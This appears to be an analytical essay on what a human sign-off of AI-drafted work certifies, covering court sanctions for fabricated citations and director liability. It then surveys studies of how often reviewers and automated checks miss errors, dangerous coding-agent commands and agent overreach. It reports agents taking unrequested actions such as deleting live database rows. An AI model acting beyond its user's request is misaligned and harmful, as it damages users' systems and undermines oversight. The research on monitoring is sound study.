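English lawyers owe a similar duty under their professional codes. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered the conduct of two sets of lawyers. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim for temporary housing. She denied using AI tools for her research, and the court found that she had given no coherent explanation for the citations. The law centre that had hired her never checked barristers' citations. When the other side's solicitor wrote that the cases did not exist, the centre's head approved a reply drafted by Forey that referred to "cosmetic errors".

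In the second case, the solicitor Abid Hussain had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake decisions carried the name of the judge who was reading the papers.

The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, even when someone else did the research. It saw no difference between relying on such research and relying on a trainee's work. By that standard, Cranford would have breached his duty in England too. Contempt of court is harder to prove because the lawyer must have known the material was false, or at least had no honest belief that it was true. The court thought Forey might have met that test but decided not to pursue her for contempt, partly because she was so junior and others had been responsible for supervising her.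 It referred her, Hussain and the head of the law centre to their regulators. A paralegal who had passed the messages along was not at fault, since she had told her supervisor everything and followed his instructions.

Butler Snow's warnings helped it in Alabama, but the English court was less impressed by warnings because lawyers had not followed AI guidance that had been available for more than a year. The court said that in future cases it would ask what managing partners and heads of chambers had done in practice.

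Courts have been reluctant to add special rules for AI. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi said in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that it had once considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked the result. It decided against this because lawyers already had to submit accurate papers. It fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank about how the errors got there.

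England may take a similar course. In *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation, the Civil Justice Council proposed no further rules for documents that carry the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports a proposed exception for witness statements at trial, where lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI. The exception makes sense because a witness statement is supposed to give a person's own recollection, and a lawyer cannot check in a database, as they could with a citation, whether the witness would have chosen those words.

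The checking that lawyers must do is becoming more time-consuming. In *Fletcher*, the court noted that the typical error is now a false quotation or a wrong statement of law attributed to a real case. *United States v. Farris* (2026), from the appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, is an example. Steven Howe, a lawyer with a clean 40-year record, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from a major legal publisher. He then worked on the draft for six hours. Every case cited in the final briefs was real, but three quotations were not, and one decision was described as having reversed a longer sentence when it had upheld it. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but has to read the decision to discover that a brief has its result backwards.

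Howe spent six hours improving the text but did not check it against its sources. The court found that he fell short of his duty by leaving staff to supervise the AI's work, and that using a tool from a reputable supplier did not excuse him. It removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal.

Courts disagree more about lawyers who relied on other people. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the Chicago appeals court only admonished a lawyer who had copied two fake cases from someone else's brief. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached their professional duties, but fined two of them $3,000 each and didn't fine the third. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the brief at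 the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. He arguably checked no more than Lunsford did, but he had less time and didn't try to avoid the consequences.

Penalties for firms have also varied. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes an Illinois state court that ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and his firm $49,500 over fourteen misrepresented points of law, while Butler Snow paid nothing.

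### Directors who approve accounts

Directors approve documents that most of them could not have written. They may rely on managers and accountants, but the Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011) limits how far they can do so. Centro, a shopping centre group, published accounts for 2007 in which one of its companies classed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term although it was due within a year. The accounts also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the company had given after its financial year ended. Managers had prepared the accounts and the auditors had approved them. A few months later Centro could not refinance its loans, and its share price collapsed.

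The Federal Court of Australia held that the directors had breached their duty of care. They did not have to be accountants, but they knew, or should have known, that large loans would soon fall due. A director who knew this and read the balance sheet carefully would have asked why it showed so little short-term debt. Directors can leave specialist questions to specialists, but they have to read the accounts themselves and compare them with what they already know about the business.

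When the directors complained about the volume of their board papers, Justice Middleton answered that a board can control how much information it receives and can take more time to read it. That answer is fair to a board, but less fair to someone like the purchasing manager, who probably didn't decide how many contracts would reach her. The penalties were mild. The non-executive directors received no penalty beyond the public finding against them, the chief executive paid A$30,000, and the court banned the former finance chief from managing a company for two years.

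Under American securities law, directors must check some parts of a document more thoroughly than others. Before a company sells securities to the public, it files a registration statement. If the statement is materially false, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue everyone who signed it, as well as every director. A director has a defence if he investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe that the statement was true. He doesn't have to investigate parts that a named expert prepared or certified, such as audited accounts, as long as he didn't believe they were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so.

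*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), decided by a federal court in New York, concerned a builder of bowling alleys that went bankrupt the year after it sold bonds. Auslander, a banker who had just joined the board, signed a loose signature page without knowing that it belonged to a registration statement. The court accepted that he could rely on the auditors for the audited figures, but held him liable for the errors elsewhere because he had verified nothing. It also held the company's two founders liable. They probably found the document hard to follow, if they read it at all, but the court considered that irrelevant. The director who had drafted the registration statement as the company's lawyer was liable too, because he had taken the officers' word for things he could have checked in contracts and minutes.

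Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States to personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and its financial statements fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the company's controls, the procedures meant to bring important information to them, and state that they have evaluated whether those procedures work.

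The Act therefore lets officers rely on subordinates much more than Rule 11 does. No chief executive could verify every number in an annual report, and many companies have lower managers sign internal certificates for their own parts of it. The Act's weakness is its reliance on what the officer knows. Section 906 makes it a crime to certify a report while knowing that it does not comply, with up to 20 years in prison if the false certification is wilful. But the first chief executive tried on such charges, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted by a jury in 2005, although five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. An officer who signs an AI-drafted report without reading it is in a worse position in one respect, because she knows she has not reviewed it.

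### Can an AI tool take the expert's place?

An AI tool cannot be an expert under section 11. The term covers accountants, engineers and others whose profession gives their statements authority. These experts must consent in writing to the company's use of their work, and they become liable for their part. Investors who cannot sue a director over the audited figures can therefore sue the auditor. If a director could rely on a language model in the same way, investors would lose the director as a defendant and have no expert to sue instead.

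General laws that protect directors who rely on others also refer to people. Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act protects a director who relies on employees, professional advisers, experts or fellow directors, if the director acts in good faith and independently assesses what they say. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees or carefully chosen advisers. English law has no such list, but the High Court held in a 1999 case about the collapse of Barings Bank that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it.

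Suppose the machinery company's finance chief gives the board a cash forecast drafted by AI. The law allows the directors to rely on him if they reasonably believe that he is competent and has examined the forecast. If they know that he only forwards what the software produces, that belief is hard to defend. A director who asks the AI tool directly is not relying on any of the people the Australian law lists. Delaware's law also lets directors rely on company records, so a director there could argue that the AI's output is a company record, but a court may well not accept fresh analysis as a record.

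A director might object that the model could be more accurate than the finance chief, and by late 2026 it often would be. Accuracy matters, because nobody expects a director to redo a spreadsheet's additions by hand. But people trust those additions because they have long experience of spreadsheets and can usually trace a wrong total easily. Evidence that an AI tool had prepared similar forecasts correctly for two years would help a director show that she took reasonable care, even if it does not make the tool an adviser. The Sarbanes-Oxley approach suits this situation best. The officers would treat the tool as part of the company's controls, test it regularly and state the results, without pretending that a colleague had done the analysis.

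None of this would have protected the Centro directors, because the court expected them to notice a figure that contradicted what they knew, even though the auditors were real experts.

### Signing in bulk

In the late 2000s, American mortgage companies tried to mass-produce certifications. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims personal knowledge of the facts. Jeffrey Stephan of the lender GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 such documents a month. If he worked eight hours a day, 21 days a month, he had about a minute for each. He admitted that he did not personally know the facts he was swearing to. Other companies had similar employees, whom the press called "robo-signers" when the practice came to light in 2010.

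The banks called the problem technical because most of the borrowers had stopped paying. This resembles Butler Snow's argument that its legal points were correct, and it fails for the same reason. Even if the borrower owed the money, the signer had sworn that he knew the facts when he didn't. In a Maine case where Stephan had signed the affidavit, the judge withdrew the ruling for the lender and ordered the lender to pay the homeowner's legal costs.

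In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over affidavits signed without review and many other abuses. The settlement required people to review the evidence for an affidavit before signing it. It also prohibited bonuses that rewarded haste, which was sensible because people who sign 10,000 affidavits a month do so at their employer's direction.

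In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for. When the two didn't match, the system prepared a denial for a company doctor to sign. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials. Cigna says that the system only matches codes, uses no AI and runs after patients have been treated, so nobody goes without care because of it.

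Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. They argue that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. If so, even a correct denial could break that promise, because a doctor signed it without making that judgement. Since January 2025, California law has explicitly barred algorithms, including AI, from denying care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision.

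These cases also show how an approval log can become evidence. The purchasing manager approved forty contracts of 6,000 words each in four hours. That is less damning than 1.2 seconds for a medical claim, but if she had certified that she had read all forty, the timestamps alone would have shown that she had not. A log cannot, however, prove that she read any particular contract.

### Who may sign off Linux code

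The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, have defined precisely what a signature certifies. Since 2004, everyone who submits a change, or "patch", has had to add a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives their name. By adding it, they certify under a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, because they wrote it, adapted it from suitably licensed work, or received it unchanged from someone who certified the same thing.

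The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the model and tools.

The certificate covers where code came from, and other lines cover whether it works. "Tested-by" means the named person ran the patch successfully. "Reviewed-by" means they examined it and know of no serious problem that should keep it out, though they don't guarantee that it does what it is meant to. A maintainer who passes a patch on also adds a sign-off, and can rely on the previous one for the code's origin without claiming to have written or tested it. If Butler Snow had used such labels, Cranford would have had to ask who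 had put their name to "citations checked", and would have learned that nobody had.

The system works less well for the origin of the code, which is the one thing "Signed-off-by" does certify. A programmer knows whether she copied a function from another project, but she usually can't tell whether a model reproduced it from its training data, and reading the function more carefully won't help unless she recognises it. Code-matching software can catch close copies, but only of code in its database. Her sign-off makes her responsible for the patch, but her claim about its origin may rest on little more than the model's usual behaviour.

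## How often do reviewers catch errors in AI drafts and actions?

Most of the duties described so far rest on the assumption that anyone who looks at a draft will notice its errors. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* thought that even a spot check would have exposed the false citations. That was probably true of invented cases, but it is less clear that a check would expose a reversed liability cap in the thirtieth contract of the afternoon. Whether it is fair to blame the purchasing manager for missing it depends on how many careful readers would have caught it.

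Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the items for review. Because they know what is wrong, they can calculate the miss rate, which is the share of errors or dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through. Records of everyday approvals are much more common, but they rarely show which approved items were faulty.

The harm also depends on how often the drafts are wrong. If 5% of an agent's invoices contain an error and the billing manager misses 60% of those errors, 3% of all invoices (0.05 × 0.60) go out with an error. Her review is far from reliable, but it removes two in five errors.

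### Commands that a coding agent wants to run

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual review, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it takes an action such as running a command. In auto mode, a separate AI check examines each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic tested which arrangement stops more of the dangerous commands.

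It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permissions. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, a miss rate of 86.4%. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

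Testers blocked only 6 commands that the software check would have allowed, while the check blocked 800 that a tester had approved. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943. Adding a person to the check would have reduced the number of misses from 116 to 110.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at a random point, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

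The experiment has other limits. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no files of their own to lose and no colleagues to answer to, so some may have reasonably assumed that nothing they approved could do any harm. A developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her employer's customer database. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative, and it published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

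In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep anyone safe. He also points out that the check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that more realistic conditions would probably narrow it but not reverse it, though the 13.6% may not apply well to developers working on their own systems.

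Anthropic also reported that real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't measure how often they miss dangerous commands, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands if one in 200 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude sets out what it intends to do, so they are willing to refuse. But they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they find either.

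The 97% figure also excludes prompts that users have turned off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic also compared outcomes by having an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is closer to real life than the experiment, but it is weaker in that users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

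People without a software background did better in a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. But those who had to approve every action still let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's request (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

### Replies to patients and clinical notes

Doctors are experts in what they approve, and their mistakes can injure patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, with 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients and could edit each draft before "sending" it.

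Four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a mistake in the name of a medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within days, as a stomach bug.

Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the child's symptoms. Yet 90% of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

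Each faulty draft was sent without any changes by 35% to 45% of the doctors, but at least 65% missed the error. So at least a fifth of the doctors edited each faulty draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that somebody checked the content, which matters for companies that treat edits as proof of human review.

The experiment shows that a doctor's approval is a poor guarantee that a draft is safe, but it doesn't show that the AI made the replies worse. No group of doctors wrote replies from scratch for comparison, and some of those who missed the ketoacidosis when reviewing the draft might also have missed it when working from the patient's message alone. The sample was also small, with twenty doctors from one hospital system and four errors, and nobody's health depended on the answers.

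In real use, clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health workers in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the replies an AI had drafted. This doesn't show that they caught errors in the rest, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

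*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collected published detection rates and reports that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught roughly a quarter to a third each of false statements and omissions. One would expect people to miss many more omissions, because a reader can notice a false statement in a clinical note, but nothing on the page shows that an allergy has been left out.

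AI reviewers are much worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues corrected notes of medical consultations to match the transcripts, made copies with a single error each, and had eight designs of AI reviewer rate both versions. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, the reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the versions apart when the flawed one contained an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. When shown one note at a time, none of the eight designs flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than complete ones.

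The most sensitive method the researchers tried lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes. The automated check easily outperformed people on dangerous commands, but that result is little guide to clinical notes, where the two seem about equally poor.

Clinicians and software may catch more omissions in AI summaries together than either does alone. *CARE* (2026), a paper on a safety tool for medical summaries, reports an experiment in which three clinicians reviewed AI summaries with and without automated flags for possible omissions. All three found more real omissions with the flags. According to Fox and colleagues, the same paper found that clinicians with the source document beside them caught 50.4% of omissions. With the tool, the share rose to about 79%, with 56.7 percentage points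 coming from the flags alone and 22.3 from additional omissions the clinicians found.

The 79% is generous because it counts an omission as found if the tool flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians independently marked only about half of the flagged items. Only about 18% of the flags pointed to a real omission, and the clinicians' own marks were no more precise. The researchers call these results preliminary, which is fair given that only three clinicians took part.

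### Code that an agent has written

Code suits studies of seeded errors because researchers can check objectively whether a short program meets its specification. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case.

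To find and fix the silent defects, participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right. Even so, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, a miss rate of 61%.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where reviewers missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had found it. An approver's honest testimony that she was certain may therefore give a court very little evidence of how well she checked.

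Success rates varied widely around the average. Participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects the researchers had planted, against 17% for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The task mattered more than self-rated skill, with the group's success rate ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which asked for a running total of a customer's charges.

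The most encouraging result is that people improved. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Every participant got this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the software.

A recent visible failure may also help reviewers catch errors, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it could easily change in a larger study.

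The participants did small exercises in a laboratory while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Professionals who have to maintain the code for years have more reason to examine it, but they also have to review much larger changes in systems that nobody fully understands.

### What happens to agent-written code in real projects

Many software projects publish their pull requests, so researchers can see who reviewed each one. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 61% had no recorded review. AI tools were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest. By their counts, a human took part in the recorded review of about 16% of all the pull requests.

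Many projects review little of anyone's code. In projects that had received pull requests from both agents and humans, 71% of the agent-written ones had a recorded review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. AI tools did most of this reviewing. By the same counts, a human took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

The comments in these reviews did differ. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agent-written code were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Most other comments were classed as "human review", but that category includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A developer may also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so neither the absence of a recorded review nor an approval proves whether anyone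 looked at the code.

Review practice also changes quickly. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked only at merged pull requests. The share of agent-written ones that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. This suggests that developers became more careful after an initial period of enthusiasm.

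But the comparison depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable share for human-written code was 21.5%. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues say both choices are defensible. The same problem arises whenever the purchasing manager approves the work of an agent she instructed herself.

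Other researchers have followed individual reviewers over time and found that they became less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of human-written code declined. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller, so easier work doesn't seem to explain the rise in approvals.

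*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) included the calendar date in its analysis of similar data to test whether approval rose because the agents had improved over those months. Approval still rose with a reviewer's experience, and the date made almost no difference. The pattern held for about 65% of reviewers, so a large minority did not become more lenient. The paper also found that half of people's comments on specific lines were no longer than 11 words, which is little text for judging how hard anyone was thinking.

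Neither paper shows how many of the approved changes had defects. A reviewer who approves more might be clicking without reading, or she might have learned which jobs a particular agent does well. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites contrary evidence from Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers paid closer attention, or just that the code was worse. Pull-request records are good evidence of how much reviewing goes on, but nobody can calculate the share of bugs that reviewers miss without knowing where the bugs are.

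### Legal and financial drafts

Lawyers now sign AI-assisted text every day, but there is little evidence on how often they catch errors in it. Courts have described many false citations that lawyers missed, but the ones lawyers caught never reached a judge, so court cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate. An experiment could measure it by giving practising lawyers AI-drafted contracts or briefs with planted errors and counting how many they found. Few, if any, such experiments seem to have been published.

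Such an experiment would have to measure at least two catch rates, one for errors present in the draft and one for errors of omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can rely on AI, makes this distinction. A lawyer can check a misquoted judgment against a legal database. If the draft leaves out a controlling decision, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and the paper argues that she can find it only by redoing the research herself. A lawyer who verified every citation in a brief could therefore catch all the errors present in the text and still miss every omission.

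The paper goes a little too far in concluding that reviewing the output cannot satisfy the lawyer's duty, even in principle, because expertise gives a reviewer some idea of what should be there. An employment lawyer who knows the leading case on unfair dismissal will notice that a brief on the subject doesn't mention it, just as the court expected Centro's directors to notice that the short-term debt was missing. But she is unlikely to notice that a brief omits a precedent she has never heard of, and a junior lawyer, who knows fewer precedents, is likely to notice fewer omissions.

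The reversed liability cap is in the text, so a reader could in principle find it. But it looks wrong only to someone who has the template in front of them or remembers which way the clause should go.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) comes close to measuring how often people catch errors in AI-drafted financial briefs, but its reviewer was an AI model. The model checked the briefs against the company filings from which the figures came. When it had the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Lijo notes that this is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

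The closest human evidence comes from an experiment on management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo describes. They chose a business problem that looked ordinary but that the AI model handled badly. Consultants with the AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The consultants were working with the model and not just approving a finished draft, so this figure doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors. It does suggest that business professionals can accept plausible but wrong analysis and make mistakes they would have avoided by working alone.

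### Human checkpoints in AI-assisted research

The best evidence that human review is useful, despite what the studies so far might suggest, comes from *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026). In that study, AI agents carried out complete social science studies, from the research question to the draft paper. They used three modern health surveys and a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

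In one version, the agents worked without interruption. In the other, a human researcher had to approve the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally the decision to publish. Three experts judged the results of 100 runs of each version. They found a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that the numbers didn't support, in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the runs with human checkpoints.

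The improvement can't be credited to the checkpoints alone, because the second version also used fixed computer code for the data processing and statistics, while the first let the AI write its own. Zhu and colleagues ran a further 80 studies in which they varied the two features separately. Adding the checkpoints reduced failures from 35% to 20% with fixed code, and from 70% to 45% without it. Each group had only 20 runs, so the differences were three and five failures, and chance could explain much of them, although failures fell in both comparisons.

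The researchers also counted a human refusal to publish as a success. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research out of journals, but a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect record by that measure. The choice probably had a large effect on the results of the main experiment. With the checkpoints, 35% of runs still lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, yet only 16% counted as failures. Presumably the human refused to approve most of the flawed studies that weren't counted as failures.

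One of these refusals shows how a checkpoint can work. The agents had compared people in the countryside with people in cities to try to estimate whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. The comparison is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed clearly that they weren't. The AI reviewers at first understated the problem and suggested ways around it. By the last checkpoint, the records listed it as a reason not to publish, and the human researcher rejected the study.

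This reviewer had a much better chance of catching an error than the purchasing manager did. She had a few large decisions to make, a test result that pointed to the flaw, and the authority to stop the project. The experiment didn't record how long the researchers spent at each checkpoint or how much they read, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered. Still, the result makes it likely that people can stop bad AI work when the question is narrow enough and somebody has put the evidence in front of them.

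### Comparing the miss rates

| What was approved | Reviewers | Miss rate | Design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands from a coding agent | 1,053 paid testers | 86% (about 83% early in a session, 95% after 50 or more prompts) | One dangerous command per session, in a test environment | Anthropic |
| The same commands | Automated check | 11% | The same commands, without a person | Anthropic |
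| Agent actions beyond the user's request | 34 people without a software background | 40% | Simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of them beyond the request | Yan |
| Replies to patients | 20 primary care doctors | 67% | 18 AI drafts, 4 of them faulty | Biro and colleagues, in PcMED Project |
| Omissions in medical summaries | Clinicians | About 50% | Review with the source document alongside | *CARE*, in Fox and colleagues |
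| Silent defects in agent-written code | 36 programmers | 61% (72% before feedback, 49% after) | Six tasks each, two with a silent defect | Dissanayake and colleagues |

The average share of AI errors that people miss depends on how the groups are weighted. The simple average across the testers, Yan's participants, the doctors and the programmers is about 63%. If every decision counts equally, the average is about 76%, because nearly three quarters of the decisions come from Anthropic's testers.

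Weighting the experiments differently would not solve the problem, because each one counts something different as a miss. A tester missed a command by clicking "approve", while a doctor could rewrite half a message and still miss the error in it. A programmer had to find the defect and repair it. Some of the actions Yan counts as misses were fairly harmless, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, and a sensible person might have approved them on purpose.

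The researchers also decided how hard the errors would be to catch. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed 25% of the defects in one task and 92% in another, so a different choice of tasks could have produced almost any miss rate between those two. The frequency of errors also varied, from one dangerous command in a session to a silent defect in every third programming task. Errors may be rarer in everyday work than in any of these experiments.

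In medicine, it isn't always clear what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which ten clinicians judged whether problems flagged by an AI reviewer were genuine. The clinicians agreed with one another only slightly more than moderately careful guessing would predict.

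## Why do approvers miss errors?

An approver may miss an error because she decided that more checking wasn't worth the time, or she may look straight at the error and not notice it. A company that wants fewer mistakes needs to know which happens more often, because someone who is saving time may respond to better information or higher stakes, but someone whose attention has lapsed may not.

### How much checking pays

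Lijo calculates how long a sensible person would check an AI draft. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, and let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error in a draft that has one. Repairing the error takes R minutes. If it gets through, someone spends c minutes dealing with it later.

The chance of finding an error comes from a 1946 US Navy report on search. Someone who looks steadily, with no idea where the error is, finds it within V minutes with probability

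1 − e^(−V/κ).

After κ minutes, she has a 63% chance of having found it, and after twice as long, 86%.

Each further minute of checking costs a minute. In return it may turn up an error, which saves c − R minutes, the difference between fixing the error now and dealing with it later. At the start, the expected gain is q(c − R)/κ for each minute spent. If that is less than one minute, she should approve the draft unread. The error rate at which the gain is exactly one minute is the break-even error rate:

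b = κ / (c − R).

Above break-even, checking pays at first. The gain then shrinks by a factor of e^(−V/κ), because if there was an error she has probably found it already. She should stop when the gain is down to one minute, which happens after

V = κ ln(q / b) minutes.

Suppose an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and a missed one wastes 600 minutes later. Checking saves time only if more than 5/590, or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. If 5% do, the approver should check each draft for 5 × ln(5.9), or about 9 minutes, which finds 83% of the errors. Each draft then takes an average of 14.4 minutes of her company's time, with 8.9 spent on checking, 0.4 on repairs and 5.1 on the effects of missed errors.

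Now suppose she believes the error rate is only 0.5%. That is below break-even, so she approves everything unread. She looks efficient, but each draft leads to an average of 30 minutes (5% of 600) of later trouble, about 16 more than if she had known the true rate. She would waste less time if she overestimated the rate. If she believed that half the drafts were wrong, she would check each one for 20 minutes and waste only 7 of them.

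After a long run of good drafts, an approver could easily come to believe that the error rate is 0.5%. But by Lijo's calculation, she would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. Drafts she approved without reading don't count towards the 352.

### Why better drafts may not mean fewer mistakes

The table shows what the formula predicts for a company that keeps replacing its agent with a more accurate one, if the other numbers stay the same and the approver always knows the true error rate.

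| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

Until the error rate falls below break-even, a better agent saves the approver time but doesn't make the approved drafts more accurate. She stops checking once the chance that a draft still contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%, whichever agent wrote it. A high miss rate also doesn't prove carelessness. In the table, an approver who checks exactly as much as she should still misses 85% of the errors when the error rate is 1%.

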